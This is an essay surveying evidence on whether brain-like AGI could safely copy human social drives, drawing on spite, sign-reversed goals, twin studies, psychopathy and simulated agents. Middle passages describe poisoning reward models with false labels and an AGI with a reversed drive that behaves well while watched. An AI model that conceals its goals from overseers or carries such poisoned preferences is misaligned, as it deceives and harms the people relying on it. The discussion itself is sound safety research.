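An AGI could also learn spite that nobody copied into it. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They describe several ways training could produce such an agent. If developers keep whichever competing agent scores highest, an agent can win by harming the others. An agent known to be spiteful may also get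 its way more often, because rivals expect it to fight even when fighting would badly harm it. Or it may simply learn spite from people who retaliate when it does them no good.

Training could fail to correct a tendency to punish too harshly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Then nobody betrays anyone, so no one ever carries out the punishment, and training provides no evidence that it is excessive.

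Macé and colleagues think a general wish to harm everyone is rare in humans. But a desire for revenge is ubiquitous, and spite towards other groups is widespread and seems to have played a large part in genocides. Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, and using fewer games in which one side can gain only what another loses. It is still unclear whether such games teach spite. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions then-unpublished experiments by the organisation on this question.

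### The near-miss argument

An indifferent AGI might kill everyone, but it would have no wish to make anyone suffer. Brian Tomasik therefore worries about what he calls a near miss, an AGI whose values are almost right. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he argues that many near misses could plausibly cause much more suffering than an AGI that only wanted paperclips, because they would create many more beings of the kind humans sympathise with. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call such outcomes "suffering risks" to distinguish them from extinction.

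In Tomasik's extreme example, an AGI has a perfect description of human values, V, but an error makes it maximise −V. It would fill every galaxy it could reach with torment. A more accurate description would make the result worse. If V included sympathy for insects, the AGI would torment them too.

His milder example is an AGI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, so many of them live with depression or anxiety. Each would suffer far less than in the extreme case, because the suffering would be accidental. A copy of Sympathy Reward could fail like this if it slightly misestimated *p* and created minds that only seemed pleased.

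Tomasik offers a rough calculation for someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the possible suffering. An AGI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while one with that value reversed would produce all the suffering possible. If the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million, giving the AGI this value does more harm than good on average. For someone who mainly wants more happiness, the same calculation supports giving the AGI that goal, because the default future contains little of the possible happiness and a reversal would destroy only that little.

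The figure of one millionth is made up, and Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He has no firm view on whether near misses are worse overall. An AGI with slightly wrong human values might at least avoid the worst agonies, while one with the goal of making paperclips might simulate creatures in terrible pain if that helped it plan.

### How likely a reversed sign is

Engineers might catch such a mistake with safeguards that Tomasik himself mentions, such as error-correcting memory, sanity checks, and independent teams that each write the goal. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, adds that most simple goals would lead an AGI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people. Only an AGI that singles out what people most dread would produce a fate worse than death. But an AGI that optimises V is already close to one that optimises −V.

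A reversal has happened at least once, on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a bug that flipped the sign of a language model's reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped a second term, which kept the text fluent. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Anyone reading the output would have spotted the problem at once, which supports the objection. But a capable AGI with a reversed drive would have a reason to behave well while people were watching.

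Reversals in learned parts of a reward function may be harder to spot. Reward models are the networks that score a language model's answers during training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as the better one. Before this, one model never preferred harmful advice in any of the eight fields tested. Afterwards, it did so in the other seven fields 86 per cent of the time if the false labels concerned medicine, and 97 per cent if they concerned finance. Its score on a standard test fell by only about 5 points and was still higher than an unaltered rival's.

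The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, where the model preferred the harmful answer 17 or 37 per cent of the time. The labels were also deliberately and consistently wrong, so the experiment is better evidence of how far a reversal can spread than of how often one would occur. Under Byrnes's plan, programmers who mislabelled an AGI's concept of distress as contentment would reverse part of its sympathy, even if the code contained no sign error.

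Yudkowsky would prefer that an early AGI contain no full description of what people consider worse than death. He considers a simpler patch that adds a harmless event to the goal as the worst thing imaginable, so that an AGI with its goal reversed would pursue that event instead. This patch fails because the AGI would recognize that the event matters only because its own goal mentions it, and would leave it out of any successor it built.

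Sympathy Reward can't easily omit a description of suffering, since it has to recognise suffering to penalise it. Engineers could make it respond only to pleasure by treating every negative *p* as zero. If the sign were then reversed, the AGI would want a world without pleasure and might kill everyone to get it, but it would get no extra reward from hurting them. Tomasik similarly argues that a moral theory that valued happiness and ignored suffering would be the safest to reverse. With the correct sign, though, the AGI would have no direct reason to ease the pain of someone it could not make happy, such as a dying patient.

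## How much people differ in their social drives

No two people have exactly the same social drives, yet most people treat others decently most of the time. This is the best everyday evidence for graceful degradation, which means that the loss of value stays in proportion to the copying error. If one person can have much stronger sympathy than another without either being dangerous, a copy whose sympathy is somewhat too strong or too weak might be safe too.

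Researchers can't measure social drives directly because nobody has found the brain circuits that produce them. Instead, they measure what people do with money, what people say about themselves and, occasionally, what people will risk for a stranger. Upbringing and circumstances also affect all of these.

### Money for a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money and lets them decide how much to give another player, who has no say. The recipient is usually anonymous, so a purely selfish player would keep everything. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the results of many such experiments. About 64 per cent of players gave something, and the average gift was 28.3 per cent of the money.

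Few players behave like the average. When economists pooled the choices of 15,016 people from 53 papers, gifts to another person clustered at nothing and at half of the amount available. Women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men to another person and 10.9 points more to a charity.

More than a third of the players gave nothing, but they did not necessarily lack sympathy. They could not see or hear the recipient, so they got few of the cues that Byrnes thinks trigger the drive, and they may have been generous to their friends. Some of those who gave half may have felt little for the recipient and followed a rule about fairness.

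In some versions of the game, players can also take money from the other person. Engel reported that this option had no statistically significant effect on giving, but when Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014, they found that it reduced giving substantially. Adding the option presumably doesn't weaken a player's sympathy, but it makes giving nothing look fairly decent rather than mean, since the player could have taken money instead. So some of the giving seems to come more from Approval Reward than from Sympathy Reward.

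### Altruism in 76 countries

Engel's players were mainly students. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people, using representative samples from 76 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population. The survey asked how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros or a comparable sum in their own currency. The researchers chose these questions because the answers had predicted what people did with real money in experiments.

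The difference in average altruism was statistically significant for 80 per cent of all pairs of countries. But differences between countries accounted for only 12.3 per cent of the total variation. The rest was among people in the same country.

Some of that remaining variation is noise, because people don't answer the same question the same way every time. Falk and colleagues calculate that if the answers were very unreliable, the true share of variation between countries would be about three times the measured share. They are confident that it is not more than half. In almost every country, people with stronger social preferences were also more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers, so the answers were not all noise.

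Still, different measures of altruism can give very different results. In another global survey, people said how important it was to them to do something for the good of society. Across the 35 countries with both measures, the correlation was only 0.20.

The survey also asked about willingness to take revenge and to punish unfair behaviour. A country's average on these questions was almost unrelated to its average altruism, with a correlation of –0.13. This is mildly encouraging for Byrnes, who wants to copy sympathy without spite, although national averages can't show whether the two are separable in an individual brain. Countries with more vengeful populations also had more frequent armed conflicts. War may make people vengeful, but it is also possible that ordinary differences in hostile drives do more damage than ordinary differences in kind ones.

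### What twins can and cannot reveal

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers can therefore estimate a trait's heritability, the share of its variation in a population due to genetic differences, from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins.

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020) combined the results of earlier twin studies. Heritability was 48.3 per cent for emotional empathy (sharing other people's feelings) and 26.9 per cent for cognitive empathy (understanding those feelings). Growing up in the same family also made twins somewhat more alike on tests of emotional understanding. These results roughly fit the idea that people learn to understand emotions while their genes do more to set how strongly they respond, but other theories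 could explain them too.

Differences in empathy appear early. *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008) studied how 409 pairs of young twins responded when their mothers and examiners pretended to be in pain. The children became more empathetic on average between 14 and 36 months. Those who responded more strongly than others at one age also tended to do so at another, and those who responded more strongly to their mother tended to respond more strongly to the examiner.

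Genetic studies have had less success finding the genes responsible. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* examined 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe who had filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy. Common genetic variants together explained about 11 per cent of the differences in their scores, but no single variant had a statistically significant association with the scores. This is consistent with many variants each changing the strength of empathy slightly. This kind of study could easily miss a rare mutation that removed a drive altogether.

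The questionnaire may also exaggerate some differences. Women scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than men on it, but the sexes differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations in how much they give another person in the dictator game.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that comes from genetic differences, not the share of the trait itself that comes from genes. Having a nose depends on genes, but its heritability is close to zero because practically everyone has one. Similarly, if everyone had a sympathy drive of the same strength, that drive would add nothing to the heritability of empathy, even if nobody could be kind without it. Twin studies, which estimate heritability, therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if the drive were missing.

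They do suggest that even a perfect copy would not produce a single, predictable set of values. Identical twins presumably start with almost the same innate drives, but with a heritability of about a half, they can still differ considerably in emotional empathy. Some of that difference is measurement error. The rest comes from their different experiences, and people do not usually think it makes one twin a failed copy of the other.

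### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people, at the generous end of the range, have surgery to give a kidney to someone they have never met. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper about children who choose to become vegetarian, cites an estimate of about 4,000 such donations in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022. The American figure is roughly one adult in 60,000.

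*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 132 of these donors and 215 other people who had made rare sacrifices to help others, such as heroic rescuers and aid workers, with 207 ordinary adults. The clearest difference was in honesty-humility, roughly an unwillingness to gain at other people's expense. Five of the six groups of altruists scored higher on this trait than the ordinary adults.

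The altruists also cared more about people they barely knew. In an online task, 275 of the participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, and then made a series of choices between keeping money and giving it up for someone on the list. The usual formula for the results is

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here N is the person's place on the list, v is how much the participant will give up for them, and V₀ is where the curve starts. The number k determines how quickly generosity falls with social distance. It was lower in four of the six groups, including the kidney donors.

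Abigail Marsh of Georgetown University, who has led much of this research, says that kidney donors will sacrifice as much for the hundredth person on the list as an average person will for the twentieth. If V₀ is the same for both, a donor's k must be a fifth of the average. For example, if we invent a k of 0.05 for an average person and 0.01 for a donor, the average person would give up a sixth of V₀ for the hundredth person and the donor would give up half. The donor, though among the most generous people in the population, would then value a near-stranger only about three times as much as an average person does.

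Rhoads and colleagues found that four of their groups, again including the kidney donors, were less prone than ordinary adults to personal distress, the tendency to become preoccupied with one's own upset in an emergency. Donors therefore don't simply have more of everything that makes up sympathy. This fits Byrnes's point that a person who finds another's suffering unpleasant has a reason to look away. Making an AGI more distressed by the sight of suffering might make it less helpful.

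Rhoads and colleagues asked two groups of about 200 American adults what distinguishes extraordinary altruists, and neither group predicted the actual pattern. Engineers who relied on their own intuitions about kind people might strengthen the wrong drive.

Self-reports are not much better. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos et al., 2016) compared 16 kidney donors with 28 other adults. The donors reported more concern for people in trouble but did not score higher on overall empathy or on a questionnaire about everyday good deeds such as holding doors open. With so few donors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

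Brain scans suggest that kidney donors have a stronger form of a response that other people also have. Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* reports that the right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was larger in donors than in 20 other adults and responded more strongly to frightened faces. The scans cannot show whether the donors were born with these differences.

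So far, the donors' unusually strong concern seems to do no harm. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022, *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*) found that 61 donors were more committed than 58 similar adults to helping everyone impartially, but no more willing to harm some people to benefit others. The two groups did not differ in their basic values. Donors also don't seem to neglect the people closest to them, who do not describe worse relationships (*Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*).

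People who donate an organ to a stranger are the best human evidence that sympathy can be stronger than usual without leading someone to override other people's wishes. But donors must pass extensive screening before surgery, which probably excludes some people whose concern for strangers comes with serious problems. Donors also help by giving up something of their own, and have no power to force help on anyone.

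### How rare serious harm is

People vary this much in generosity, but the worst forms of harm are rare. Worldwide, fewer than one person in 10,000 dies by homicide in a typical year. Even if every victim had a different killer, fewer than one person in 100 would kill anyone over a 70-year life. But more than a third of people in the dictator game give a stranger none of the money they have just received for nothing, so most people who give nothing will never kill anyone.

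Homicide is a narrow measure because it leaves out deaths in war, as well as assault, abuse and neglect, which are much more common. It also doesn't show why people refrain from killing, and some may do so only because they fear prison or revenge. But if ordinary weaknesses in sympathy were enough to make people murderous, homicide would be far more common, unless fear were stopping nearly everyone who would otherwise kill.

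### Human values as a region

Grace uses human variation to argue that an AI's values need not be exactly right. People would arguably still disagree somewhat after reflecting as long as they liked. If so, human values cover a region in the space of possible values rather than a single point. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the future should be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide it.

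She thinks one person might also reach different conclusions if they reflected twice, reading different books or meeting different friends each time. If so, a slightly misaligned AI could have the values its designer would have reached on another occasion.

On this view, the AI's values need to be close enough to human ones. Grace points out that people may also learn many of their values from examples. If they do, differences between people's values and errors in an AI's values come from similar processes and may be similar in size, and more training data could make the AI's errors smaller. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its designers' values, since its real values could be almost anything. She acknowledges that nobody knows how close is close enough.

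The argument sets a fairly low standard. The region contains every human, including people almost nobody would want in charge of the future, and "no worse on average" allows some very bad outcomes. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, even another person's ideal future could be nearly worthless, so an AI inside the region would be little comfort. Grace replies that the problem would then be more general than AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who fears AI but would trust a randomly chosen human with the same power, though it does not show that the resulting future would be good.

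Engineers building a brain-like AGI from a partial list of social drives could also leave one out, which would put the AGI outside the range of human variation. Almost everyone in the studies above probably has all the main social drives to some degree, so the evidence is much more about misweighted drives than missing ones. In the budget example, halving the weight did little harm, but a weight of zero could still be ruinous, and a survey of people whose weights all lay between a half and two could not have shown this.

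A few people seem to lack a social drive almost entirely, as in psychopathy. They are much better evidence about the effects of leaving a drive out of a copy than the ordinary variation among people is.

### Outside the human range

Even for misweighting, the human record covers only errors as large as those people naturally show, and nobody knows how large those are. Falk and colleagues report altruism in standard deviations from the world average. Someone two standard deviations below it is less altruistic than about 98 per cent of people, but their sympathy might be half or a tenth of the normal strength. The scale has no true zero, so it can't distinguish between the two.

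The formula for social distance allows amounts to be compared, and it showed a gap of about threefold between average people and kidney donors for a near-stranger. An engineer choosing a weight for sympathy without a good theory could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and human experience gives no reason to expect the resulting AGI to be only slightly odd.

Keeping every drive within its own human range would also not be enough, because the drives have to fit together. Natural selection has acted on whole people, and those with a disastrous combination of drives would presumably have left fewer descendants. The strengths of different drives could also be correlated because the drives share genes or circuits. In Byrnes's theory, for example, anything that makes the main social circuit respond more strongly should increase both sympathy and the desire for approval.

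How unusual a combination of drives is depends on how strongly the drives are correlated. Suppose that the strengths of two drives each follow a bell curve, and that an AGI has one drive two standard deviations above the human average and the other two below. Neither strength is remarkable alone, since about one person in 44 is at least that far from average in a given direction. If the drives vary independently, about one person in 430 has a gap at least as large in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about one in 30,000. With a correlation of 0.9, it is less than one in a billion billion, so probably no human has ever had such a gap.

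The mismatch might be harmless, or it might produce something like the AGI that is sympathetic enough to want everyone blissful but cares too little about their approval to ask first. To stay inside Grace's region, engineers who set each drive separately would need to know how the strengths of the drives correlate in people, as well as how much each varies. They cannot learn this from donations and questionnaires, because every gift or answer reflects several drives at once.

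## What happens when a social drive is missing: people, animals and artificial agents

Evidence about missing social drives comes from imperfect cases, because nobody can remove one drive from a person and leave everything else in place. Some people seem to have had very little sympathy since childhood. Others lost part of the brain in infancy or have never felt pain. Biologists can disable a single gene in an animal, and programmers can delete a single term from an artificial agent's reward function. Deleting a term is the cleanest omission, but the agents are far simpler than people.

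### Psychopathy

In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people with psychopathy, a personality disorder, who seemed charming and intelligent but felt no remorse, had only shallow emotions and could not love anyone. Psychologists widely believe that such people also react unusually weakly to others' fear and pain. If so, they are the nearest human equivalent of an agent without Sympathy Reward.

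The standard test for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. An assessor interviews the person, consults their records and gives them a score from 0 to 40, with 30 as the usual threshold. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and put the prevalence at 4.5 per cent across all tests, but at 1.2 per cent in studies that used the checklist or its short version. Among North American prisoners, 15.7 per cent of men and 10.3 per cent of women reach the threshold. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the paper put the figure for people who had committed homicide at 27.8 per cent.

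We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how dangerous psychopathy is. If 0.7 per cent of people kill someone during their lives, which is about the highest share consistent with worldwide homicide figures, and the 1.2 per cent of people with psychopathy make up 27.8 per cent of killers, then about 16 per cent of people with psychopathy would kill someone, compared with about 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Their risk would be about 30 times higher, but about five out of six would never kill anyone.

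The estimate depends heavily on the true prevalence by the checklist, which could be anywhere from about zero to 3.7 per cent. At 3.7 per cent, only about one in 19 would kill. The checklist also gives points for juvenile delinquency, breaking parole and committing many kinds of crime, so some of its connection with violence comes from how it is scored.

Cleckley thought many people with psychopathy never commit a crime, though he expected them to be deceitful and self-centred. Psychologists now call those who neither commit crimes nor attack anyone "integrated psychopaths". Some seem to do well at work. In three samples totalling only 668 managers and other employees, 12.9 per cent met the researchers' criteria for psychopathy, compared with 1.9 per cent in samples of the wider community.

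Psychopathy may involve very weak sympathy rather than none. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, the evidence generally favours the view that people with psychopathy differ from others only in degree, and the threshold of 30 is a convention. If so, a complete omission of sympathy might be worse than anything psychologists have observed. People with psychopathy may also differ from others in more than sympathy. Cleckley listed an absence of nervousness among their traits, and Byrnes thinks that anxiety helps keep people's attention on those who suffer.

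### Callous children

Psychologists describe some children as having callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Genes strongly influence these traits. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 twin pairs, whose mothers rated them at 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5 per cent of the variation in the children's starting level and 43.6 per cent of that in how the traits changed with age. The first figure is well above the 48.3 per cent for ordinary emotional empathy, though the two come from different kinds of measurement. Mothers may also see identical twins as more alike than they are, which would inflate the genetic estimates.

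Bad behaviour seems to have different causes in callous children than in others. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* cites a study of seven-year-olds by Viding and colleagues in which antisocial behaviour had a heritability of 81 per cent when it came with callous-unemotional traits and 30 per cent when it did not. Both estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap, but the difference is what we would expect if some children misbehave because of a weak innate drive and others because of their surroundings.

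Callousness doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. The same table has a separate entry for children who were callous but not unusually antisocial, and *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* describes the overlap between callousness and conduct problems as large but incomplete. A weak drive therefore makes harm more likely but not certain, even in children, who have had less time than adults to learn that cruelty damages their reputation.

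Some children may also become callous without having a weak social drive. Psychologists distinguish a "primary" variant, with little anxiety, from a "secondary" variant, with more. They suspect that the secondary variant is often an adaptation to hardship, such as abuse. However, Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) note in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* that few studies had tested this directly. If the psychologists are right, engineers who saw an AGI behave callously could not tell from its behaviour alone whether they had copied a drive badly or trained the AGI badly.

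### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

A drive might be necessary only for learning values, or also for keeping them. The best human evidence on this comes from damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. Its lower middle area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, helps connect situations with emotions.

Neurologists have described two people who suffered prefrontal damage as infants. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable homes with devoted parents, and their siblings behaved normally. But by their early twenties, both had a history of lying, stealing and abusing or threatening other people, and neither showed guilt. The woman was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs, and the man neglected his child. Their intelligence was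 normal, but they thought about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do.

The same neurologists had studied more than 25 people who suffered prefrontal damage as adults. Those patients also made bad decisions, but they usually harmed themselves more than anyone else. They rarely stole or became violent, and they could still explain how a person ought to behave.

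In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) studied more patients and found a similar difference in moral judgement. People whose ventromedial damage had occurred in childhood were unusually willing to approve of breaking a moral rule, or physically hurting someone, for their own benefit. People whose damage had occurred in adulthood rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did. Participants with psychopathy answered like those with childhood damage, even though a typical psychopath does not have this kind of brain damage, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

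Ventromedial damage in adulthood does have some effect on moral judgement. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites several studies in which patients with this damage were more willing than other people to harm one person to benefit a larger number. They seem to keep the rule against selfish harm but lose some of the usual reluctance to harm one person to help several.

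The younger patients did worse, which is surprising because children usually recover from brain injuries better than adults. Even children who lose the whole left cortex in infancy, including the areas that normally handle language, end up with language problems that seem milder than these two patients' social problems. One explanation, in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, is that the ventromedial cortex helps a child learn which emotions go with which situations, and other parts of the brain then store what was learned. An adult who loses the region would still have years of stored lessons that an infant lacks.

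A gambling game in which players draw cards from four decks gives some idea of what goes wrong. Two decks pay $100 a card, but after penalties players lose $250 for every ten cards they draw. The other two pay only $50 a card, but players gain $250 for every ten. Healthy players learn to prefer the second pair, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky card. The two patients with early damage kept choosing the losing decks and didn't sweat beforehand, though a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. In Byrnes's terms, the steering part of the brain still reacted to events, but the thought of a bad outcome didn't trigger a reaction.

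Patients injured as adults play the game just as badly. Since both groups now have the same problem, those injured as adults presumably behave better because of what they learned before their injury.

These cases are imperfect examples of a missing social drive. The damage was in the cortex, which belongs to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, and the drives may have been intact but unable to shape what the patients learned. The two patients were also poor at planning, which helps explain their debts and lost jobs. Their crimes were impulsive and easy to detect, unlike those of a capable AGI. Only two other cases of such early damage were on record at the time, and both patients had lifelong behavioural problems. But *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies in which earlier damage led to milder intellectual problems and more severe social and moral ones.

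The difference between the groups is relevant to Byrnes's claim that a desire fades once it stops predicting reward. The adult patients in the original comparison still mostly respected other people at least a year after their brain damage. Values may therefore last for some time after the signals that formed them weaken. But the damage might have slowed unlearning as well as learning, and a brain-like AGI running much faster than a human brain could unlearn in days what would take a person years.

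On this evidence, omitting a drive from the start would be a more serious error than having it fail later. It is unclear whether engineers could repair the omission by adding the drive to an AGI that had already grown up without it. Treatment programmes did not help the two patients, but they could not restore the missing tissue.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. If sympathy works by simulating another person's feelings with one's own, these people should find it hard to sympathise with someone who has broken a leg.

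People born unable to feel pain still seem to empathize with others who are in pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that they feel distress when they see pictures of bodily injuries. Brain scans by Danziger and colleagues, described in *Walking a fine line*, found that seeing another person's pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in these patients, as it did in other people. Both regions also respond when people feel pain themselves.

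According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, the patients also used additional prefrontal regions, so they may work out what the other person is going through, while most people simply feel it. Consistent with this, patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy had stronger responses to others' pain in regions near the middle of the brain, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Perhaps a person with enough general concern for others can learn to extend it to a feeling they have never had.

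The brain scans show normal activity in the patients' insula and cingulate cortex, but this is weaker evidence of shared suffering than it seems, because these regions might respond to anything important, whether or not it involves pain. The patients' reported distress is harder to explain without shared suffering.

A sudden loss of pain has a different effect from a lifelong one. When hypnosis reduced pain in people who normally feel it, their brains responded less to other people's pain. People who have always relied on their own pain to understand that of others may have no alternative ready, whereas people born without pain have had a lifetime to develop one.

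People born unable to feel pain lack an experience that sympathy normally draws on, but they presumably still have the drive behind sympathy. They also know fear, grief and disappointment, any of which could stand in for pain. Their case is some evidence against one of Byrnes's worries, that an AGI lacking some human feeling would be unable to recognise it in others. An AGI without a body might still learn to care about someone's broken leg, provided it had something like distress and a drive that made other people's distress matter to it.

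### Voles without oxytocin receptors

The prairie vole, a small North American rodent, is one of the few mammals that form lasting pairs. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* defines a pair bond as a long-term emotional association between mates. Bonded voles stay close to their partner, attack strangers and become distressed when separated. Researchers test for a bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger.

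For decades, biologists believed that this attachment depended on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* describes evidence from behavioural, drug and gene-transfer experiments. When researchers infused oxytocin into the brains of female voles, for example, the females came to prefer a partner to a stranger. The females formed no such preference if the researchers also infused a drug that blocks oxytocin.

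In 2023, Berendzen and colleagues reported that both male and female voles born without working oxytocin receptors still formed pair bonds, according to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*.

One explanation is that several signals support attachment, and a brain that grows up without one of them may rely more on the rest. An adult brain would have no time to adjust when a drug suddenly blocks oxytocin. Vasopressin, a closely related hormone, is an obvious candidate for one of the other signals, because blocking one of its receptors in male voles before they mate also prevents them from forming a preference for their partner. Alternatively, the drugs may have affected something besides the oxytocin receptor, in which case the receptor was never as important as it seemed.

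The compensation for the missing receptor was incomplete. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, females without the receptor were less friendly when they first investigated an unfamiliar male, and a brain region involved in reward was less active. Their affection towards a partner, however, increased over time. Males without the receptor, by contrast, were friendlier to unfamiliar females. A test that recorded only whether a bond formed would have missed these differences.

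The experiment removed one component of the attachment system, and perhaps not the whole drive. It suggests that a copy could leave out a chemical signal, or one of several overlapping circuits, and still work. But a developing brain can rewire itself around a missing part, while a reward function written by programmers doesn't adapt in this way. Engineers who relied on the vole result and copied only the oxytocin pathway might leave out the other pathways that let the voles bond without it.

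### Agents that share each other's hunger

In a computer simulation, researchers can remove a social drive completely and change nothing else. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) describes one such simulation, based on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh.

Two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, a high level has a 10 per cent chance of dropping, and it stays low until the agent eats. Only one agent, the possessor, has food, which it can eat or pass to its partner. A trial ends early if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

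The possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward depends on how far its needs are from being met. In some versions, the researchers added the partner's need to its own at half weight:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Researchers compared four agents. The first cared only about its own energy. The second did too, but it could see whether its partner was hungry. The third shared its partner's need but could not see it, and the fourth could both see and share it.

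The two possessors that shared the partner's need kept both agents alive for long periods. The other two hardly passed any food, whether or not they could see the partner's hunger. The possessor that shared the partner's hunger without seeing it passed food too often, as a precaution, while the one that both shared and saw it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. The same difference between sharing hunger and only seeing it appeared in two larger simulated worlds where the agents had to move around.

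Yoshida and Man worked out in advance that eating was always the selfish possessors' best choice, so it is unsurprising that they did not learn to share. The experiment bears slightly on Millidge's suggestion that empathy might spill over from an agent's concern for itself. Any such effect was too weak to produce sharing, but these tiny networks received their own energy and their partner's as separate inputs, so they had little reason to represent the two in the same way.

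A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), made the partner's energy invisible. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression. This resembles how Byrnes thinks people read one another's feelings. The researchers also tried an untrained decoder with random settings, which amounts to a drive that acts on a badly wrong estimate of how the other agent feels. The table gives the pair's average survival time, in steps, in a simple world where the possessor had to carry food to its partner. Where there are two figures, they come from different ways of showing the expression to the possessor.

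| The possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived the partner's state but did not share its need | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Shared the partner's need | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Did both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

An agent that misread its partner still did several times better than one that didn't care. The margins of error on the untrained results are large, up to about 800 steps either way. Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoder to help at all, and it did not help in the original food-sharing game. Still, in this small example, a mistargeted drive did much less harm than a missing one. Any concern for the partner gave the possessor a reason to deliver some food, and in that world even badly timed food was useful.

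### Guilt and envy

Other experiments give agents a dislike of inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula from behavioural economics. For a group of N agents, the reward that agent i learns from is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is what the agent earns, and the sums cover all the other agents. The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalizes it for having more. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt. If α is 5, being one apple behind everyone else counts against the agent as much as losing five apples. In the games, the agents compared running totals of recent earnings, because they didn't all eat at the same moment.

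Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents could also fine one another. The agent imposing the fine lost 1 point, and its target lost 50. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

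The effect of leaving out a term depended on the game. Agents that felt guilt solved Cleanup, with two of the five regularly cleaning the river, but envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, whereas a single envious agent could save the orchard by fining those who ate too much. If engineers had left guilt out of a copy and tested it only in Harvest, they might have concluded that guilt was not worth copying.

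The useful drive in Harvest was envy, which is unpleasant. This fits Byrnes's worry that jealousy and a sense of fairness may be hard to separate. Envy also led to fines that used up much of what the group gained. Guilt avoided those losses but left agents open to exploitation, and it worked only when nearly every agent had it.

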